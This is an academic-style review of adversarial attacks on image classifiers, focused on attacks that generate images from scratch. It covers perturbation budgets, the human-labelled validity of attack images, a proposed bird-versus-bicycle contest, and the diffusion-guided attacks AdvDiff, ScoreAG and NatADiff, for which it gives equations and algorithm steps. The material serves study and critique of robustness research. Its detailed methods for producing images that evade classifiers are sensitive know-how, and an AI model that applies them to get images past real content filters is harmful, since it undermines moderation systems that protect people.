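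To find such images, their program took a test digit, slightly shifted and rotated images of other classes from the dataset, and picked the one closest to the digit. It then moved the digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class. At a budget of 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the human label of 21 out of 100 digits. At 0.4 it changed 37, and the hand-made alterations succeeded 88% of the time.

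Tramèr and colleagues tested the 0.4 images on a classifier by Zhang and colleagues that was certified to output the correct label for 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, including those that people still gave the original label, the classifier's output matched the original label 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct here too, but the guarantee now forces the error. Unlike Song and colleagues' images, which the certificate doesn't cover because they lie outside the ball, these lie inside it, so the classifier must still output 3 after a 3 has been changed into a 5.

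More robust classifiers tended to match the new human labels less often. Among the images that changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. Training for a larger budget may therefore reduce errors on perturbed images whose correct label stays the same, but add errors when the perturbation changes the correct label.

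An attack can apparently change an image's true class even within 8/255, the budget common for photographs, and not only within the unusually large budgets used for MNIST. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their best classifier got 73.71% of the 10,000 test images right under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. They accepted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, or 28% of the attack's apparent successes. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same label as the classifier, which suggests that the attack had produced a picture of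 another class.

Four labellers, three of them from the research team, are too few to determine the rate. The pictures are also very small, and attacks on robust networks seem to fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Even so, the study weakens the idea that only from-scratch attacks have doubtful labels. A small budget makes it likely that an image keeps its true label, but this is least likely among the images where the attack appears to have worked.

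Tramèr and colleagues prove that repairing the budget with a perfect measure of distance would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place an image closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another. Given one labelled image of each class, we could then classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

### Is every mistake an attack?

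If any misclassified image counts as a success, the attacker hardly needs a generative model. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Against a classifier with a 1% error rate, 300 random images will include at least one error about 95% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues used this attack to criticise perturbation defences, many of which increase the error rate on ordinary images and so make the attack easier. The criticism also applies to from-scratch attacks, because even an unguided generator will eventually produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

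In a separate passage of the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with part of this argument. He argues that the volume of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, finds errors nearly every time in a set of points that has zero volume. Goodfellow would weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often one is likely to appear. In one example he cites, a defended model is a better choice than an undefended one only if the specified attacker is present at least 7.1% of the time.

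Goodfellow's criteria resolve the objection but require more of the attack. A from-scratch attack should produce valid errors more efficiently than unsteered sampling from the same generator, or give the attacker something that sampling cannot, such as the choice of target class that Song and colleagues' targeted attacks offered. Without a baseline, an untargeted attack's success rate does not show that steering had any effect.

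### Limits that return under other names

Attacks without a perturbation budget still have limits, such as the distance terms in Song and colleagues' search and in AT-GAN. An attacker using a diffusion model has to choose a guidance strength, and too much guidance can spoil the image or change its class. A critic could say that these attacks still have a budget, but that it limits the generator's controls instead of the pixels.

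A latent bound resembles a perturbation budget in that both preserve the label by keeping an image close to a starting point that probably shows the right class. But with a latent bound the starting point is a generated image, so its label is only as reliable as the generator. A defender who knows the perturbation budget can also train for it or prove something about it, whereas the attacker chooses the latent bound to avoid ruined images and can change it at any time. Two nearby latent vectors may also produce images that differ by far more than any usual pixel budget, so a pixel certificate doesn't guarantee protection against a short move in latent space.

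The attacker is also limited to images that the generator can make, so a failed search doesn't show that the classifier is safe from all new images. The term "unrestricted" fits the set of images that would count as a success better than the set that any one program can search.

### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues are sceptical of the stop sign example common in this literature. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. Both methods work in any light and from any angle, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs however good its classifier is. The objection that small perturbations are unrealistic doesn't apply to a specially manufactured sign, but making one still costs more than using a bag.

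Simple attacks also work on digital images. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the best MNIST defence of the time to 0% by making large, obvious changes to only the background pixels of each digit. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit in a random direction, which required no access to the classifier's weights and found an error after a median of six queries. These attacks aren't limited to small perturbations either, but they start from a labelled digit, so a person can easily check that the digit is still there.

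The objection is weaker when the attacker wants to deliver the image itself. Someone trying to get prohibited pictures past a social network's filter gains nothing by covering the camera, and human viewers must still recognise the content. A newly generated picture works for this attacker if any example of the class will do. It does not help someone spreading a compromising photograph of a particular person, because the result has to show that person, and the obvious method is to alter the existing photograph. From-scratch attacks are therefore plausible in a fairly narrow range of cases, mainly uploads and messages where the attacker controls the whole file and cares more about the category than the individual. Even then, the attacker would have to find it easier to generate and check new images than to draw a line across an existing one.

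### A contest without a budget

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to try to set fair rules for attacks of any kind. Human judges would decide each image's label, so the contest would not need a perturbation budget to keep an original label valid. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained that this made it possible to accept arbitrary images.

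The task had two classes, bird and bicycle, which people can tell apart reliably and ordinary classifiers can learn to separate perfectly. At least three judges would examine each submission, and all of them had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The largest bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. Drawings, toys and sculptures did not count, but photorealistic renderings did, so a sufficiently convincing generated image could qualify. These rules made labels more certain, but they also excluded many pictures that people easily recognise, such as a cartoon bicycle or a bird half behind a branch.

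A defending classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It lost if it gave the wrong class for even one valid image, but it could abstain on any number of adversarial images. To stop it from abstaining on everything, Brown and colleagues required it to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without error. This answers much of the test set objection, because the classifier can abstain on some hard ordinary pictures instead of having to classify them all correctly. An image generated from scratch must also cause a wrong answer without triggering an abstention, since the classifier can abstain without penalty if it detects something odd.

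Attackers would have the defence's full code and weights. The first defence to survive 90 days after a prize was offered for breaking it would win half of the prize pool, and teams that broke a defence would win smaller prizes. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought the judges had accepted an ambiguous picture. Each team could submit only ten images a day, because people had to inspect them all. A generator can produce thousands of candidates in a day, so the limit under these rules would be how many images people could inspect.

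Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, all of which altered existing photographs. Two changed pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. Brown and colleagues warned that a defence could pass the warm-up without solving anything. They demonstrated this with a defence that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the input and rounding the output to 0 or 1, which left the attacks without useful feedback.

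Brown and colleagues list the results in the project's code repository. A standard network trained on ImageNet got 1.6% of the images right under one of the two pixel attacks and 4.0% under the other, measured on the 80% of images where it was most confident. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on every test. The organisers wrote that this entry "claimed to solve the warm-up" and that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository still lists the contest as yet to begin, and there is no sign that it ever opened.

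## How is a diffusion model steered towards a misclassified image?

With a diffusion model, an attacker can alter the partly generated image at any step as well as the initial input, whereas a search inside a GAN can change only the generator's input. AdvDiff, an attack by Dai and colleagues, uses the victim classifier to shift the image slightly towards misclassification at each step, without changing the diffusion model's weights.

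### Sampling from noise

Number the steps from n, where the picture is pure static, down to 0, where it is finished. In training, the noisy version of a real image x₀ is

xₖ = √αₖ · x₀ + √(1 − αₖ) · η,

where η is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The number αₖ is close to 1 when k is small and close to 0 when k is near n. The network predicts η from xₖ, k and, in a conditional model, a class label y. If η̂ is its prediction, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the finished picture:

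x̂₀ = (xₖ − √(1 − αₖ) · η̂) / √αₖ.

The sampler then mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before. DDIM, a sampler that adds no new randomness, computes

xₖ₋₁ = √αₖ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₖ₋₁) · η̂.

Suppose αₖ is 0.25, a pixel in the noisy picture has the value 0.90, and the network predicts 0.60 for its noise. The estimate for the finished pixel is (0.90 − 0.866 × 0.60) / 0.5, or 0.76. If αₖ₋₁ is 0.36, the pixel's next value is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 0.94. The value changes little, but the finished picture now contributes 0.46 of it instead of 0.38, and the noise contributes 0.48 instead of 0.52.

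An older sampler, DDPM, adds new noise at every step. It computes xₖ₋₁ = μₖ + σₖ · z, where the mean μₖ depends on xₖ and η̂, z is the new noise, and σₖ sets its size.

The predicted noise also shows how to make the noisy picture more probable:

∇ log p(xₖ) ≈ −η̂ / √(1 − αₖ),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. To steer a diffusion model, one adds other gradients to this one.

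### Guidance towards a class

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy picture of class y has two factors, p(xₖ | y) ∝ p(xₖ) · p(y | xₖ). Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p(xₖ | y) = ∇ log p(xₖ) + ∇ log p(y | xₖ).

The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this method, classifier guidance, in 2021 to make a model trained without labels produce a chosen class. In the DDPM sampler, it replaces the mean μₖ with

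μₖ + s · σₖ² · ∇ log p(y | xₖ),

where the guidance scale s sets the strength of the push. As Kollovieh and colleagues note, Dhariwal and Nichol used a special classifier that takes the noise level into account.

Ho and Salimans then found a way to do without the classifier. They train one network both with class labels and with an empty label, ∅, and combine its two predictions:

η̃ = (1 + w) · η̂(xₖ, y) − w · η̂(xₖ, ∅).

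The formula exaggerates the difference the label makes. If the network predicts 0.5 for a pixel's noise with the label and 0.2 without it, w = 1 gives 0.8. The difference made by the label corresponds to the gradient of an implicit classifier, p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) / p(x), so a larger w favours pictures that are clear examples of y.

AdvDiff uses classifier-free guidance to steer the image towards the intended class. At the same time, it uses classifier guidance, with the victim model as the classifier, to steer the victim's prediction towards a wrong class.

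### AdvDiff line by line

The attacker picks an intended class y, such as ImageNet's "mushroom", and a different target class t. The DDPM version of the algorithm runs as follows, where f(t | x) is the victim classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class t.

1. Draw the starting noise xₙ from a normal distribution.
2. Compute the classifier-free prediction η̃ for class y and take an ordinary sampling step to xₖ₋₁.
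3. Give xₖ₋₁ to the victim, compute the gradient of its log-probability for t, and replace xₖ₋₁ with xₖ₋₁ + s · σₖ² · ∇ log f(t | xₖ₋₁).
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until the picture is finished. If the victim outputs t, store the picture.
5. Compute the same gradient on the finished picture x₀ and add it to the starting noise: xₙ + a · σ̄² · ∇ log f(t | x₀), where a is a second scale and σ̄² is the noise variance at step n.
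6. Go back to line 2 with the corrected noise, for a fixed number of rounds.

As written, the algorithm doesn't stop at the first success. It completes every round and returns the last picture that fooled the victim.

On ImageNet, Dai, Liang and Xiao set s to 0.7 and a to 0.5 and ran five rounds of 200 sampling steps, or 1,000 steps per image. They used a latent diffusion model with DDIM, which has no random term σₖz to add the push to. *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff* explains that the DDIM version instead subtracts √(1 − αₖ) · ∇ log f(t | xₖ) from the predicted noise, which has the same effect because the predicted noise is a rescaled gradient. For MNIST, Dai and colleagues used DDPM with 500 steps a round, s = 0.5 and a = 1.0.

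A latent diffusion model works on compressed images, so the gradient from the attacked classifier has to pass back through the decoder that restores the full image. Neither version of the published algorithm shows this step.

### Where the extra term comes from

The push in line 3 follows from Bayes' rule plus several approximations. At each step, the attacker would like to draw xₖ₋₁ from the pictures that are plausible given xₖ and y and that will lead the victim to output t. The probability of such a picture is

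p(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ, y, t) ∝ p(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ, y) · p(t | xₖ₋₁, xₖ, y).

The first factor is the ordinary sampling step, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For the second, Dai and colleagues use the victim's own output, f(t | xₖ₋₁). They then treat its logarithm as a straight line near μ. With g for its gradient at μ,

log f(t | x) ≈ log f(t | μ) + (x − μ) · g.

Adding this to the logarithm of the normal distribution and completing the square gives

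−‖x − μ‖² / 2σ² + (x − μ) · g = −‖x − μ − σ²g‖² / 2σ² + constant.

The right-hand side is also a normal distribution, with the same variance and mean μ + σ²g. Sampling from it means taking the ordinary step and adding σ²g, which is line 3 with s = 1.

The straight-line approximation is reasonable if the step is small. Dai and colleagues also compute the gradient at the sampled picture xₖ₋₁ instead of at μ, which they justify by the same small step size. Neither assumption looks like a problem with hundreds of steps.

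Replacing p(t | xₖ₋₁, xₖ, y) with f(t | xₖ₋₁) makes a more serious assumption. It drops y, and so treats the labels t and y as independent given the noisy picture. This is correct for a finished picture, because the victim's output depends only on the pixels, but it is wrong for a noisy one. For example, a blurred digit could still become a 3 or an 8. Given only the blur, the chance that the victim will label the finished digit 8 may be one half, but it is much lower if we know that the diffusion model is going to draw a 3.

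In the early steps, the overall shape is still undecided, so the easiest way to raise the probability of "8" is to draw more of a real 8. The push therefore leads towards a label flip instead of a misclassified 3. Classifier-free guidance towards the 3 counteracts this. The outcome depends on the balance between w and s, and the derivation gives no rule for setting it.

Dai and colleagues derive the correction to the starting noise in line 5 similarly, but the approximation is much harder to defend here. They assume log f(t | x) is linear between the finished picture x₀ and the starting noise xₙ. These are about as far apart as they can be, because almost nothing of the picture remains by step n. Knowing which pixel changes would raise the target's probability in a finished picture of a mushroom therefore doesn't help much in deciding how to change the starting noise.

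Line 5 is better understood as a heuristic that needs experiments to justify it. Dai and colleagues report that more rounds raise the success rate against an accurate classifier but distort the noise and reduce image quality. They also found that the push in line 3 alone fools the victim most of the time, and they recommend few rounds.

### Showing the victim a cleaner picture

Line 3 gives the victim a noisy picture, although an ordinary classifier has been trained only on clean ones. In the early steps the picture is close to static, so the victim's gradient for "toaster" probably has little to do with toasters. Dai and colleagues observe that guidance has little effect in this phase, and suggest training a separate classifier on noisy pictures. This was Dhariwal and Nichol's solution, but it suits an attacker less well, because the new classifier would make its own mistakes and the attacker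 needs images that the victim gets wrong.

Another solution is to show the victim the estimate x̂₀ in place of xₖ. Statisticians know the relation behind it as Tweedie's formula, which can be written as

x̂₀ = (xₖ + (1 − αₖ) · ∇ log p(xₖ)) / √αₖ.

If the gradient is exact, x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₖ. It contains no noise, so the victim classifier can label it without retraining, but it can be blurry. For example, if xₖ fits a bird facing left and a bird facing right equally well, x̂₀ is a blend of the two. It becomes sharp only once little noise remains in xₖ.

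ScoreAG, by Kollovieh and colleagues, works this way when it generates images from scratch. They start from the probability that the victim will output t once the picture is finished:

p(t | xₖ, y) = the average of f(t | x₀) over all finished pictures x₀ that are possible given xₖ and y.

Computing the average would mean completing the picture many times at every step. The method instead classifies a single estimate, f(t | x̂₀), obtained in one step from the current picture. The network that makes the estimate also receives the label y, so the method doesn't have to assume that the two labels are independent.

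Classifying the average of the possible final pictures only approximates the average of their classifications. Suppose half of the possible pictures would certainly fool the victim classifier and the other half would certainly fail. The correct probability of fooling it is 0.5, but the classifier might give the blurred average picture 0.9 or 0.01. The error shrinks as the possible pictures become more alike towards the end of sampling.

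The method is also slow, because the program has to work back through the victim and then the diffusion network to find out how a change in xₖ would affect the victim's output. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, ScoreAG took 79.34 seconds per image, compared with 15.00 seconds for the same diffusion model without guidance. Kollovieh and colleagues measured these times for attacks on existing ImageNet photographs, which also require computing a second guidance term, so generating an image from scratch may take somewhat less time.

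### A one-dimensional example

What happens if the attacker increases the guidance scale? An invented example with one number per picture makes it possible to calculate the answer. Let pictures of the intended class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. People see the target class in any picture above 2.5. The victim draws the boundary too low, at 1.5, and gives the target class the probability

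f(t | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 1.5))).

Valid errors are the pictures between 1.5 and 2.5. Guidance with scale s aims at the distribution

p(x) ∝ e^(−x²/2) · f(t | x)ˢ,

whose most likely point satisfies x = 4s · (1 − f(t | x)). The diffusion model's term pulls x back towards 0, and the victim's term pushes it up.

| Guidance scale s | Most likely x | Victim outputs the target class | Label flips | Valid errors |
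|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0 | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.60 | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| 10 | 2.21 | nearly 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 2.74 | nearly 100% | 90% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of all pictures drawn from each distribution. Between s = 10 and s = 100, the attack success rate stays at nearly 100% while the share of valid errors drops from 67% to 10%. An attacker who looked only at the victim's output would not notice this drop. The most likely picture crosses the true boundary at about s = 35.

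Weak guidance works better if the attacker can discard pictures that don't fool the victim. At s = 1, about three in five pictures fool the victim, and 88% of those are valid. With no guidance, the valid share rises to 91%, but only about one picture in 15 fools the victim. For ScoreAG, Kollovieh and colleagues also recommend generating many pictures at a low scale and keeping the ones that the victim gets wrong.

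The attacker's choice of gradient also matters in this example. AdvDiff's push fades as the victim classifier's confidence in the target approaches 1, so even a tenfold increase in s moves the most likely picture by only about half a unit. Dai and colleagues also built an untargeted version, which follows −∇ log f(y | x) away from the intended class. This amounts to multiplying by 1/f(y | x), which has no upper limit, so the push continues long after the attack has succeeded.

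In the example, untargeted guidance at s = 1 yields a mixture of two bell curves, with 12% of the pictures centred on 0 and 88% centred on 4. About 82% of all pictures are label flips, and only 6% are valid errors, no more than without guidance. The effect may be less severe in practice, because real classifiers have many classes and real pictures have many dimensions. But Dai and colleagues found that image quality fell in the untargeted version, and gave the related reason that such sampling doesn't follow the normal diffusion process.

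Real pictures can also go wrong in ways that the one-dimensional example cannot show. When Dai and colleagues raised s to 10, AdvDiff tended to produce noisy textures instead of clean pictures of the target class. With thousands of pixels, patterns that look like nothing to people can raise the victim's confidence in the target, much like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. The example's scales also don't carry over to other models. ScoreAG's pictures of horses, trucks and deer stayed coherent up to a scale of 0.5 and visibly deteriorated at 1.

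Dai and colleagues argue that AdvDiff rarely flips a label because each push is too small to notice and acts on the whole picture rather than on a short latent vector. But the size of a single push doesn't determine how often labels flip, since hundreds of small pushes add up to whatever distribution the scale implies. The settings they used are a better explanation. Dai and colleagues describe the resulting changes as imperceptible, and their one mushroom example differs from the unguided picture mainly along the mushroom's outline.

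If this is typical, AdvDiff at its usual settings produces nearly the same image that the same noise would have given without guidance, with a slight change that makes the victim classifier mislabel it. In that case, AdvDiff resembles a perturbation attack on a generated image, as AT-GAN does when its distance term dominates. AdvDiff sets no limit on the size of the change, but the image shows the intended class mainly because the diffusion model would have generated that class correctly without guidance.

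### Other places to intervene

Alotaibi and Ahmed classify diffusion attacks by the role the diffusion model plays. AdvDiff and ScoreAG freeze the model's weights and use a classifier's gradient to guide the sampling. Other attacks differ in how strongly they guide the sampling, which part of the image they target, or at which steps they apply the guidance, or they change the model's weights.

AdvDiffuser, by Chen and colleagues, runs a small PGD attack inside each sampling step. After denoising the image slightly, it moves the image in a direction that raises the victim's error, keeping the total change within a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of the noise at that step. On ImageNet, the fraction is 0.4 and each step includes up to 25 PGD moves. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so its moves don't shrink, as guidance does, when the victim becomes confident.

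To limit the damage, the program stops the PGD moves for a step as soon as the victim misclassifies the current picture. An ordinary classifier will probably mislabel pictures that are still mostly static, so the program should skip the moves in many early steps and make them mostly on pictures that the victim can already classify.

Chen and colleagues argue that denoising removes conspicuous traces of the attack and leaves changes that look natural. Dai and colleagues argue, by contrast, that if denoising removes part of the attack, PGD needs larger changes to succeed, and those reduce the quality of the image. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the settings.

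*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) restricts the attack to part of the picture. It keeps AdvDiff's update rule and correction of the starting noise. As in AdvDiffuser, the user can also supply a reference photograph, whose most important regions the program blends into the picture.

Huang and Tang also attack face recognition, where the target is a photograph of a particular person. There they give the victim model the estimated clean image x̂₀ because, they explain, the model was trained on clean images. The same reason would apply to classifiers, but their algorithm gives classifiers the noisy image.

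*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) alters only 3 to 20 sampling steps, around the point where the static turns into a recognisable type of image. In 100-step sampling of celebrity faces, changing steps 27 to 22 fooled the victim classifier 99.7% of the time. Changing step 19 alone worked 37.8% of the time, even with a perturbation twice as large. The diffusion models take no class label, and the attack aims to stay close to an "original image", so it apparently edits existing pictures. A from-scratch attack could use the same timing, but it would need another way to specify the intended class.

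An attacker can also train the diffusion model on images that already fool a classifier, which Beerens and colleagues call "deceptive diffusion". The trained model would then produce misleading images by ordinary sampling, without gradients from the victim classifier or extra time per image. Like AT-GAN, which uses a GAN, this method moves the extra computation to training. The attacker has to repeat that training if the victim changes enough to resist the old errors. The labels of the attacked training images would also affect whether the new images show their intended class.

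### White-box success and running times

Dai and colleagues tested several white-box attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier's top prediction was wrong, even if the attack had a target class, and did not subtract label flips.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on WideResNet50-2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN search with SAGAN | 99.3% | 98.9% | 10.4 |
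| GAN search with BigGAN | 96.8% | 96.5% | 11.2 |
| AdvDiffuser, reimplemented by Dai and colleagues | 95.4% | 94.6% | 38.6 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 99.9% | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 99.4% | 9.6 |

Every success rate in the table is above 94%, so the table is little help in judging which attack is best. In the one-dimensional example, a rate of 99.8% is compatible with anywhere from 10% to 67% valid errors. The classifiers also had no defence, and ordinary perturbation attacks fool them almost as easily. Dai and colleagues applied AutoAttack, a standard collection of such attacks, to images from the same diffusion model, and it succeeded 95.1% of the time on ResNet-50. It took half a second per image and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

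On MNIST, the gap between the generative attacks was wider. AdvDiff fooled two ordinary digit classifiers 94.2% and 92.1% of the time, while the GAN search fooled them 88.5% and 85.6%.

In the table, AdvDiff is slightly faster than both GAN searches, but in the supplement Dai and colleagues list speed as a limitation and describe diffusion attacks as slower than GAN-based ones. They may have meant GANs that produce an adversarial image in a single pass. Running times from different papers are even harder to compare. Dai and colleagues measured 28.2 seconds per image for DiffAttack, the photograph-editing method, while Kollovieh and colleagues measured 19.14.

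AdvDiffuser was tested on faces generated from scratch, against the same adversarially trained classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 99.1% at 12.8 seconds per image, compared with 91.1% and 23.6 seconds for the GAN search.

The two success rates probably measure different things. Song and colleagues reported the same 91.1% for this classifier as a valid success rate, based on workers' labels. Chen and colleagues mention no human labels for their 99.1%. If they took the older figure from Song and colleagues, the comparison favours AdvDiffuser, because images that no longer showed the intended class counted as failures for the GAN search but not for AdvDiffuser.

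ScoreAG's from-scratch tests used a WideResNet classifier and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Without guidance, the classifier was about as accurate on generated images as on real ones. A guidance scale of 0.125 reduced its accuracy substantially, and at a scale of 1 its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below random guessing. Even at 0.125, people assigned the intended class to only 70% of the successful images. For ImageNet, Kollovieh and colleagues show a selection of misclassified indigo buntings and claim only that most have the right content.

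*ScoreAdv* reports high white-box success rates, including 97.6% on ResNet-50 and 88.7% on ViT-B, a classifier with a newer architecture. Huang and Tang used 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and measured the results' similarity to a reference, so the figures appear to describe the version with reference photographs. In the same tests, AdvDiff succeeded 92.1% of the time on ResNet-50, nearly eight percentage points less than in Dai and colleagues' own experiments. This gap is larger than most of the gaps between attacks in either paper.

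## Why do some generated images fool classifiers they were not built for?

The guided diffusion attacks with success rates near 100% were white-box attacks, and their images may not transfer to other classifiers. Collins and colleagues tested how well several attacks transfer, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Across eight other ImageNet classifiers, photographs altered with PGD caused errors 7% of the time on average, hardly more than unaltered photographs. Images from NatADiff, their own from-scratch attack, caused errors 64% of the time. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to features that many classifiers have learned to misread in the same way.

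### Photographs that many classifiers get wrong

Unaltered photographs can transfer too, meaning that several classifiers misclassify the same one. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such photographs in a dataset, ImageNet-A. The usual explanation, which Collins and colleagues adopt, is shortcut learning. A classifier can lower its training error by using any feature that tends to appear with a class, even one that isn't part of the object. If most training photographs of sharks show the sea, the classifier learns to treat water as evidence for "shark" and may misclassify a shark lying on sand. A separately trained classifier will probably learn the same shortcut, because sharks appear with water in its training photographs too.

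Collins and colleagues illustrate this with three ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. On each, they marked the pixels with the largest gradient for the wrong class, where a small change would most affect that class's score. In a picture of a school bus labelled "snowplow", these pixels lie around the bus and on the snowbanks beside the road. They lie on the snail and its shadow in a picture of a snail labelled "cockroach", and on the switch in a picture of a power switch labelled "pay phone".

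Only the bus clearly involves a misleading background. With the snail and the switch, the classifier seems to confuse objects of similar shape. Three chosen photographs can't show how common either mistake is, and gradients from ResNet-50 alone can't show whether other classifiers respond to the same pixels.

Still, an attacker could try generating images with features of the wrong class. A burger with banana-like features might mislead any classifier that uses those features to recognize bananas, whereas a pixel pattern tuned to ResNet-50 may have no effect on a classifier with a different architecture.

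### Does plain guidance only perturb the image?

AdvDiff's mushroom example suggested that its guidance adds only a small perturbation to the image the diffusion model would have generated without it. Collins and colleagues claim the same about this kind of plain guidance, and show an example in which the images with and without it look nearly identical.

One hypothesis starts from the fact that an ordinary classifier makes mistakes very close to most natural images. The classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the nearest region with the target label, while the diffusion model pulls it back towards natural images. A natural image with a slight misleading pattern satisfies both constraints, so the process doesn't need to draw any part of the target object, such as a banana.

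Two scores that Dai and colleagues report for AdvDiff offer a way to check the claim. Both compare each adversarial image with a reference image. LPIPS measures how much two images differ in a neural network's internal features, and is 0 for identical images. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and is 1 for identical images. AdvDiff's targeted version scored 0.03 on LPIPS and 0.96 on SSIM, so its images were almost the same as their references.

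The attack has no original image, and Dai and colleagues never say what they used as the reference. The most likely candidate is the unguided image that the same diffusion model generates from the same starting noise, because their supplement shows each attack's "perturbations" and discusses how they alter the benign image.

However, AutoAttack's scores don't fit this reading. AutoAttack changed clean images from the same diffusion model by at most 8/255 per value, yet the results scored 0.72 on LPIPS and 0.21 on SSIM. With the standard constants in the SSIM formula, random changes of eight levels up or down would give even a featureless grey patch an SSIM of about 0.48, and a textured patch would score higher. Dai and colleagues may have paired the AutoAttack images with the wrong originals.

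This doubt hardly affects the conclusion about AdvDiff, which the scores still support. Two independently generated images of mushrooms would not reach an SSIM of 0.96, so the reference must have been a near copy, and the only obvious candidate is the unguided image.

The timing of the guidance makes this result likely. Dai and colleagues' supplement gives a guidance range of 0 to 0.2 for ImageNet, apparently the last fifth of denoising. When Collins and colleagues reimplemented plain guidance, they also applied it only in the last 200 of 1,000 time steps. By then the layout is settled and mainly fine detail can still change. NatADiff's guidance covers the last 700 steps, and this earlier start may explain part of the difference between the two attacks.

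Collins and colleagues also had ResNet-50 average its predictions over cropped, rotated and grey versions of each image. This should weaken perturbations, which often depend on the exact position of pixels. The success rate of plain targeted guidance fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, and that of PGD from 99.4% to 14.5%. The success rate of NatADiff with a random target fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%.

AutoAttack makes small perturbations and still succeeded 79.4% of the time, so surviving the transformations doesn't prove that an image contains visible features of another class. NatADiff also had an advantage in this test because it uses image transformations while generating its images.

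### How NatADiff builds an image

Suppose the intended class is "burger" and the target class is "banana". NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gives it two prompts, "burger" and "banana and burger". At each step, the network predicts the noise with each prompt and with an empty one. If d₁ is the difference that "burger" makes to the prediction and d₂ the difference that "banana and burger" makes, the combined prediction is

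η̃ = η̂(xₖ, ∅) + 7.5 · [(1 − μ) · d₁ + μ · d₂].

The mixing weight μ sets how strongly the picture is drawn towards both classes at once. At μ = 0 the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance towards a burger. Collins and colleagues set μ to 0.2. If, for one value in the image, the empty prompt gives 0.20, d₁ is 0.04 and d₂ is −0.06, then ordinary guidance predicts 0.50 and the mixture predicts 0.35.

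The surrogate classifier also guides the image. The program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one, decodes it to full size, and makes several transformed copies. It averages the surrogate's scores over the copies and computes the gradient that would raise the probability of "banana". A pattern that works only at one exact pixel position affects each copy differently, so its effect tends to cancel out. A curved yellow shape survives a crop or a small rotation, so it still contributes to the gradient.

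The program then scales the gradient to a length of one, so the push doesn't weaken with the classifier's confidence as AdvDiff's does.

Strong guidance can push an image away from what the diffusion model would normally generate. To correct this, the program repeats steps between time steps 800 and 500. It denoises the image a little, adds the corresponding amount of fresh noise, and denoises again, five times in all, before moving on. Collins and colleagues took this method, which they call time-travel sampling, from earlier work on diffusion models. If the surrogate doesn't output the target class at the end, the program tries again with stronger guidance, up to five times. An image takes about 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 for plain guidance.

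The attacker still has to choose the target class. In what Collins and colleagues call the targeted version, the program picks it at random. In the "untargeted" version, the program picks the class whose name is most similar to the intended one according to CLIP, a network that turns text and images into comparable lists of numbers. This is technically also a targeted attack, but with an easier target, perhaps a similar breed when the intended class is a dog breed.

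Collins and colleagues varied some of these parts to see which produces the transfer. They used random targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages below include ResNet-50 itself.

| Version | Average success on nine classifiers |
|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 39.0% |
| NatADiff without image transformations | 48.7% |
| NatADiff without the two-class prompt (μ = 0) | 52.1% |
| NatADiff as used (μ = 0.2) | 56.8% |
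| NatADiff with μ = 0.5 | 69.5% |

The image transformations add about eight percentage points, which fits the idea that features that survive a crop or rotation also carry over to other classifiers. The two-class prompt, the part most directly based on shortcut learning, adds less than five points. Most of the gain over plain guidance comes from the other changes combined, including the earlier start.

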